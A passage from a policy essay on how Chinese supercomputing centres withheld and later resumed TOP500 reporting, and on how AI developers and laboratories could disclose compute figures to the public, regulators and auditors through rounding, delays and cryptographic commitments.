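| Tianhe-3 | No | 1.05, later 1.3 | Unnamed sources and Kahaner |
| CNIS | No | None reported | A research paper calls it exascale |
| LineShine | Since June 2026 | 2.198 | Official submission |

Livermore publishes El Capitan's speed but hides most of its jobs, while the Chinese centres hid their machines' speed and published selected jobs. Dongarra's report describes a LineShine job that screened 10 trillion possible drug compounds in 22.6 hours on 20,480 nodes, or about 463,000 node-hours. Livermore would not give that much detail about a warhead simulation. But researchers choose which jobs to write up, so papers are good evidence of a machine's size but poor evidence of how its operators divide its time.

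China's own ranking is less informative than the papers. Tom's Hardware's *China releases Top 100 supercomputer list for 2024* notes that the list included no exascale machine and identified one machine's maker only as "Server Provider". The 100 systems totaled 1.406 exaflops, so adding OceanLight would have raised the total by three-quarters.

### LineShine and the partial return

LineShine entered the TOP500 list in first place, the first Chinese machine to lead it since 2017. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) gives the number of cores, their clock speed and the power draw of 42.2 megawatts. Dongarra's report adds the memory, the network and the floor area, but notes that the exact processor model, its manufacturer and the process used to make it "are not stated".

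That omission is probably the most valuable secret left. The Shenzhen centre has been under US sanctions since 2021, so it risks little by publishing its computer's speed, but the factory that made the processors may still have foreign equipment or customers to lose.

The machine itself may show the effects of sanctions. In 2021 Kahaner described plans for a computer of about two exaflops at the same centre in 2022, using processors that Sugon built with technology licensed from the American company AMD. US restrictions had disrupted that arrangement. Dongarra dates the development of LineShine's hardware to 2023. If LineShine replaced the earlier plan, the restrictions may have delayed the centre by four years and also pushed it towards a Chinese design, which both supporters and opponents of export controls could cite as evidence.

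Addison Snell, who runs the research firm Intersect360, told Reuters that the surprise was that China had submitted the machine, not how fast it was. Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California thought China had returned to the list because it was "hoping to convince the world export controls are useless". Neither had direct evidence of the government's motives, and the Shenzhen centre did not immediately answer Reuters' request for comment.

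LineShine remained first on the November 2026 list, and TOP500 (2026) notes that "no other big system from China was reported". A smaller new system, owned by China Telecom, uses processors from the Chinese company Hygon and accelerators from another, MetaX, according to ServerNews' *Самый скучный TOP500 за всю историю, но с небольшим китайским сюрпризом* (2026). Both new entries promote Chinese chips, so China seems to be choosing what to show rather than returning to full reporting.

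### Use for AI

LineShine is much less impressive for AI than for Linpack. Its designers put matrix units inside ordinary processors instead of adding AI chips. Dongarra gives it a 16-bit peak of 11 exaflops, which is about a quarter of El Capitan's and equal to about 11,000 H100s. It came fourth on a test that allows lower precision, achieving 7.92 exaflops to El Capitan's 16.7. At 40 percent utilisation, it would need about 55 days to do as much computation as Epoch AI estimates went into training GPT-4, and nearly seven years for GPT-6 Astra.

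The known AI work on LineShine is scientific. Researchers have used the computer for weather forecasting, drug discovery and training models that predict the forces between atoms. The atomic-force models have about a billion parameters, compared with the hundreds of billions in a large language model. Dongarra lists 14 entries connected with the 2026 Gordon Bell prizes. Several use AI, but none is a general-purpose language model.

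The April paper also reports training its models on a second machine, the China New-generation Intelligent Supercomputer (CNIS). It has 5,632 nodes with eight accelerators each, 45,056 in all. If each accelerator ran at even a quarter of an H100's 16-bit speed, CNIS would be faster than LineShine for AI. Yet it is not among the five exascale machines on the list. Anyone who used the list to judge China's public AI computing would therefore miss CNIS, though they would see LineShine, which has no accelerators.

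The TOP500 list would still be incomplete if China submitted all its machines, because most big American cloud companies don't submit their AI clusters either. Goodrich told Reuters that LineShine would not make the top five if those companies did.

### What the withdrawal cost and what it may have gained

For five years, the fastest Chinese computer on the TOP500 list ran at 93 petaflops, when the best evidence suggested that China had one at least 11 times as fast. Foreign specialists knew much more. They had a decent estimate of OceanLight's performance within seven months of its test, but could not establish how many such machines existed or which country had the fastest. Dongarra said in 2023 that three might already be running. Tom's Hardware's *Supercomputing icon warns that China could have the world's fastest supercomputers* quotes a stronger remark that Dongarra made to the Wall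 Street Journal the next year: "The Chinese have machines that are faster." The highest published figure for Tianhe-3 was then 1.3 exaflops, against an official 1.2 for Frontier, so the claim depended on a small difference between a second-hand number and a verified one.

The engineers lost more from this secrecy than the analysts did, because they missed public recognition for their work. The Next Platform points out that more than a thousand people may work on such a machine, and the Gordon Bell Prize honours those who write the scientific programs more than those who build the computer. In June 2026 Lu Yutong, LineShine's chief designer, collected the award for the world's fastest supercomputer in Hamburg, according to Shenzhen Government Online. OceanLight's builders might have collected the same award five years earlier if their machine had been submitted to the list. Zhou Yu also warned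 that Chinese manufacturers face less pressure to compete with one another when they stop publishing results.

The ranking also became less useful. Frontier entered in 2022 as the list's first exascale machine, more than a year after the two Chinese tests. In June 2026, Fortune (2026) called the list's five exascale computers the only "publicly verified" ones in the world. That is accurate, but it no longer means that they are the only exascale computers or the fastest.

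China's gains from secrecy are harder to identify. Secrecy did not prevent the sanctions of April 2021, which came before anyone had published the test results, or the much broader chip controls of October 2022. The United States might have acted sooner or more harshly if China had openly held first place, but nobody can test that. More plausibly, secrecy let the centres avoid questions about who made their processors and how, since a TOP500 entry requires more technical detail than they were willing to publish. It also let them choose when to return to the list, which they did with a machine that was about 20 percent faster than El Capitan and used a processor designed in China.

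## Who should see which figures

A supercomputing centre can either submit its machine's speed to the TOP500 or keep it off the list. An AI developer has more options for each figure in its compute account. It can show the figure to only some readers, publish it late or round it. The right choice depends on what each reader would do with the figure and whether that reader can keep it secret.

### What each reader would do with them

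The public needs compute figures to judge what companies say about safety and to decide which laws to support. Percentages and rough totals are usually enough for that. Nobody can hold the public to confidentiality. Competitors and foreign intelligence services can read whatever is published, so a figure is safe to publish only if it is safe for them to see.

Independent researchers who study what drives AI progress need more precise figures. They want training totals for many models, and preferably the compute used for experiments too. They could work under rules like those some countries apply to research on tax records, where the data stay on a secure computer and an official checks each table before it leaves. But a paper reporting that one company's efficiency tripled between two named models would still reveal to rivals what the company most wanted to hide, so researchers might have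 to publish averages.

Regulators use training compute figures to decide which models the law covers and which to test, and they need the figures early if they are to act before release. Secrecy laws that bind officials, such as the EU's, mainly protect a company from outsiders. A government that collected a chip inventory for safety purposes might later use it to investigate export violations.

Other readers can't rely on the figures unless an auditor has checked them, and to do that the auditor needs the most detail, down to individual jobs. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) lists ways to stop auditors from disclosing what they see: company laptops that log activity, background checks, non-disclosure agreements and limits on taking copies away. An auditor might also have to wait before joining the developer or one of its competitors, as bank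 supervisors must in similar circumstances. A court could still order an auditor to hand over documents, in which case the auditor would warn the developer, if the law allowed, and ask the court to keep the documents confidential. These controls can go too far, because a company that controls an auditor's notes has a good deal of influence over the findings.

Investors mainly want to know whether a company can pay for its compute and has enough of it to grow, so dollar figures are more useful to them than FLOP totals. A private company can make investors sign non-disclosure agreements, although one fund may own shares in two rival developers. Once a company is listed, American rules generally stop it from telling important facts to only some shareholders, so any it shares with investors generally become public.

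A competitor would use the figures to decide how much to spend and which results to copy. It has a legitimate need for them only if the companies have agreed to slow down together and it wants to check that the others are complying. An auditor could tell it whether they are without giving any numbers.

Allied governments may need to know about data centres on their own territory. They can promise secrecy, though each new recipient makes a leak more likely. A rival government would use the figures to decide whether to race or to trust an agreement, and its promise of secrecy would be hard to rely on. It should get only figures that are fit to publish, or proof of one specific fact.

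### What the published proposals would share

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that only governments receive compute figures. Developers would tell them the compute, design and data of current and upcoming training runs, and list their hardware, cloud providers and data centre locations. Independent experts would receive safety test results, incident reports and descriptions of safeguards, as would other developers that contributed their own, but the public would receive nothing new. Kolt and two co-authors were at Google DeepMind when they wrote the paper, and the plan suits a company that worries more about competitors seeing its figures than about governments seeing them.

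Under the plan, the government body that receives the figures must be able to protect them, understand them and act on them, and do so impartially. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that governments will need time to build these abilities, and that information about development overlaps with information about safeguards. For example, the safety share of compute is information about development, which would go only to the government, but it is also evidence of a company's precautions, which would go to experts and rivals too.

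Coordinated disclosure, a June 2024 proposal based on how the software industry handles security flaws, would limit what the government collects. Developers and outside testers would report dangerous capabilities, such as help with designing a pathogen, to one US government office, which would alert the agencies able to prepare a defence. Reports would include the training compute and the number, kinds and location of the chips, but not the model's architecture, training data or training methods, which thieves could use to build a competing system.

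Both plans therefore send compute figures to the government, but they disagree about methods. Leaving methods out protects a developer only partly. An official with the training total and the test results could still estimate the developer's efficiency, but could not explain to a rival how the developer achieved it.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026), by Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, proposes that at least every 90 days developers publish a summary for the public of how they use their own models internally, and give auditors and regulators the details. Developers would report, as a monthly average, what share of the compute used to run models internally goes to sensitive work such as AI research. Charnock and colleagues warn that if such figures are published, competitors might learn of a new training run long before release, or might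 speed up their own research when they see a shift towards internal use. They suggest publishing less detailed figures or delaying publication briefly, and reporting confidentially where these measures are not enough.

They also choose four disclosures for companies to start with, and compute is not among them. For now they would let developers decide what to make public, but critics of secrecy don't trust developers with that decision.

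*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) rates the distribution of compute as highly sensitive because it shows a company's resources and how productive its research is. It recommends confidential reports to governments, perhaps combined into industry-wide totals. The rating applies to amounts in FLOP, whereas percentages would hide the company's resources. The paper rates yearly gains in efficiency as much less sensitive because a leading company might want to boast about them. Anthropic evidently disagreed, since it withheld METR's estimates of algorithmic progress.

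Another objection to reporting, raised by Kolt and colleagues, is that a duty to disclose safety tests could discourage developers from testing thoroughly. This problem mostly does not apply to compute figures, because companies count their chip-hours anyway. Misreporting is harder to prevent. Kolt and colleagues suggest legal penalties and approved auditors or, in a voluntary scheme, a deposit that developers get back gradually if they take part in good faith.

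### Making a figure safer to share

If a developer with a million H100-equivalents has used 6.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train a model, it could make the FLOP figure less sensitive in five ways.

| Method | What readers see | What they lose |
|---|---|---|
| Range | Between 3 × 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ FLOP | Most changes smaller than threefold |
| Share | 5 percent of the year's compute | Whether the amount rose or fell |
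| Delay | 6.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a year after release | The chance to act in time |
| Grouping | A total for five developers | Which developer used how much |
| Sealed record | A code that hides the number | The number, until somebody opens the record |

Publishing figures late protects them well from competitors, because at the usual growth of about 4.3-fold a year, a year-old total is less than a quarter of a typical new one. But late figures are useless to a regulator deciding whether to test a model before release. Combining developers' figures into one total protects little when there are so few developers. Ranges are most useful when their limits match legal thresholds, so that readers can at least tell whether a law applies.

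Cryptographers call a sealed record a commitment. The developer puts the figure and a long random number through a hash function, a public formula that turns any text into a short code, and publishes the code. Later it opens the record by revealing the figure and the random number, so that anyone can rerun the formula and check that the codes match. According to *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026), this works only if the code reveals nothing about the figure and the developer cannot match the code to a different figure. The developer can also open the record for a regulator, as *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) explains.

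Without the random number, a rival could try every possible total in less than a second, because there are only 270 totals with two significant figures between 10²⁵ and 10²⁸ FLOP.

A sealed record would have helped with OpenAI's July 2023 promise to give its Superalignment team 20 percent of the compute it had secured. OpenAI could have published a code that sealed its figure for that compute, then opened the record once the figure was no longer commercially sensitive. But it could have refused to open the record unless a contract or law required it to. A seal also shows only that the company has not changed its figure, which may have been false from the start.

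Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a way to connect sealed records to what the chips do. Devices on every data cable into and out of a data centre would compute codes for all the traffic. An auditor could later demand the data behind any code and have a secure facility check it. The researchers expect a small team of engineers to need a few months to build a demonstration device. A working system for a whole data centre would surely take longer.

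### A developer's account

The table below lists six figures for an imaginary developer. Its safety research takes 4 percent of all its compute, or 6 percent of its research compute. The other columns show a reasonable way to divide access to the figures among the main readers.

| Line of the account | Public | Regulator | Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory: 1.04 million H100-equivalents | "About 1 million", yearly | Total for each kind of chip, quarterly | Full list at any time |
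| Sites: five data centres | Countries only, yearly | Addresses and power supply, to one security agency | Full list, with visits to sites chosen at random |
| Released model: 6.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 3 × 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ at release, two significant figures a year later | Two significant figures at release | Calculation and job logs |
| Model in progress: 2.0 × 10²⁷ FLOP planned | Sealed record, opened a year after release | Estimate within 30 percent, before training | Job logs during training |
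| Allocation: 64% capabilities research, 21% customers, 15% everything else | Quarterly average, three months late | Two-week averages, monthly | Job logs |
| Safety share: 6% of research compute | Quarterly average, three months late, with the definition | The same, plus GPU-hours | Job logs and project files |

Competitors and rival governments would see the public column. Investors would see it too, along with the dollar costs in company filings. An allied government would get the regulator's figures for any site on its territory. Researchers could go to a secure room to use the exact totals for all released models, without waiting a year.

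Rounded to one significant figure, an inventory of "about 1 million" could be anything from 0.95 to 1.5 million. That range is only slightly narrower than Epoch AI's range for OpenAI at the end of 2025, so the developer gives rivals very little new information. The range for the released model is also about as wide as the one outsiders have estimated for GPT-6 Astra.

If the developer published the sealed record on the day training started, the date would reveal that a run had begun. The developer should instead publish a code on the first day of every quarter, even when it has no run planned.

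Rivals will also combine the figures. From the inventory and the allocation, they could estimate that capabilities research used between 1.9 and 3.0 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a quarter, assuming 40 percent utilisation. They still could not tell how much of that went to the model in progress. The public could make a similar calculation for safety research and get between 39,000 and 61,000 H100-equivalents. Even this rough estimate would reveal a large cut that might not show in the percentage alone.

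Publishing the released model's exact compute total after a year is the most debatable choice, because the developer might still be using the secret method that made the model efficient. The developer could ask the regulator for another year, giving reasons, and the regulator could announce any extension it granted.

The auditor would also tell the public, in a fixed format, which lines it had checked and what it could not confirm. Leaving this to developers has not worked well. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) found that the documents that companies publish with new models often mention outside evaluators only in general terms, and that reporting varies even within one company.

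### A weapons laboratory's account

The same six lines should be handled differently at an imaginary government laboratory that runs nuclear weapons simulations on 45,000 chips, each about as fast as an H100. The overseers in the table are inspectors and congressional committee members who are allowed to see classified information.

| Line of the account | Public | Overseers |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory: 45,000 chips | Exact, when the machine opens | Exact, with spare parts and purchase records |
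| Site: one secure building | The laboratory's address | Building plans and power supply, on site |
| Released model for materials science: 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Exact, in the research paper | Exact, with job logs |
| Classified model in progress: 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Nothing | Estimate before training, exact total afterwards |
| Allocation: 80% simulations, 15% AI, 5% idle | AI's share, yearly, to the nearest 5 points | Every job, on request |
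| Safety share: 10% of AI compute | Yearly, to the nearest 5 points | List of projects |

The laboratory can be as open about its hardware inventory as Livermore is about El Capitan's, but it has to be much more careful about the computing jobs it runs. Delaying publication of job records would not help, because details of a warhead can stay dangerous for decades.

AI's share is worth publishing even in rounded form. A share reported as 15 percent, rounded to the nearest 5 points, can't be more than 17.5 percent. At 40 percent utilisation, that share would provide about 9.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a year, so readers would know that the laboratory had not trained a model above California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP that year.

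A rival government would have no reason to believe the published share. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that operators rerun part of their chips' work to show what the chips were doing, but no weapons laboratory would do that for a foreign inspector. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a more suitable method, in which a security processor would issue receipts for the work each chip did. An operator running simulations could combine a month's receipts into a statement that its chips had done no AI work. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes protected areas of hardware where such checks could run without exposing code or data. The laboratory's security officers might well refuse to install either kind of hardware on a classified machine.

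Arms control has a more gradual method of disclosure. Philippe, Glaser and Felten (2019), in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, designed a sealed declaration for states that do not want to reveal military sites at the start of negotiations. The state commits to a complete list at the outset, then opens it in stages while inspectors check what it has revealed. Philippe and colleagues developed the method for North Korea's nuclear programme, but say it could serve any agreement that involves sensitive information. A government could seal a list of its AI data centres in the same way, though inspectors would still have to look for sites missing from the list.

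A state can also let others check its promises without a treaty. UNIDIR's *Demonstrative Verification Report* (2025), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, describes a country that promises to limit its missiles and periodically opens some silos so that satellites can confirm they are empty. The country uses public random numbers to choose the silos, so that nobody can accuse it of picking convenient ones. The method transfers poorly to compute because satellite images can't show what a chip is calculating.

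### The case for publishing everything

Cotra makes the best argument for near-total openness, based on experience running METR's confidential review of several companies. For months, only a small group at METR could discuss all the evidence. When the group could talk to more people, those people raised considerations it had missed. Under full openness, competitors' researchers, who know the most, could also point out anything suspicious. An engineer at Google might see at once that OpenAI's declared total was too small for the model it had released. Publishing the figures would also remove the risk of a regulator leaking them.

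Most of these benefits would come from seeing experiments and training code. In Cotra's most extreme case, the United States and China agree to let each other see their AI research. Publishing compute accounts would achieve only a small part of that. It would also expose sites to saboteurs and unfinished runs to rivals, with little benefit to the public. Auditors would still be necessary, since a company can publish a false number. For models more than a year old, though, the argument for publication is much stronger than the usual objections.

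### The case for telling only the government

One argument for giving compute figures to governments but not the public is that publication adds commercial harm without adding much safety. A government can order tests, delay a release or fine a company for lying, but a voter who reads a FLOP total can't. Governments already handle similar secrets. Kolt and colleagues point out that aviation regulators inspect new aircraft technology and financial regulators get privileged access to new products. Developers may also answer more fully if they know that competitors won't see the answers.

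The argument depends on the government being competent and impartial, which secrecy makes hard to check. Leaks are the easiest risk to reduce. The regulator can collect totals and leave job logs with the developer. It can also send information about sites to one agency and training totals to another, as Kolt and colleagues suggest for sensitive capabilities.

Industry could capture a regulator without anyone outside noticing, because officials who depend on companies for expertise, or hope to work for them, may stop asking awkward questions. Waiting periods before officials take industry jobs would help. It would also help if the regulator published yearly counts of the reports it received, the audits it ordered and the errors it found. These counts would not reveal any company's figures.

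Misuse is harder to prevent because the government has its own interests in the figures. It buys AI for its armed forces, runs its own laboratories, and may want to favour one company or punish another. Chan and colleagues warn that companies could understate how far they have automated research for fear of government intervention. Companies might understate their compute figures for the same reason. A law could limit the use of the figures to safety, but a later government could change it.

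A new government can also stop collecting the figures. When President Trump revoked the 2023 reporting order, the public had no copy of what companies had already reported to the Commerce Department. If the department had published even rounded totals a year late, researchers would still have them.
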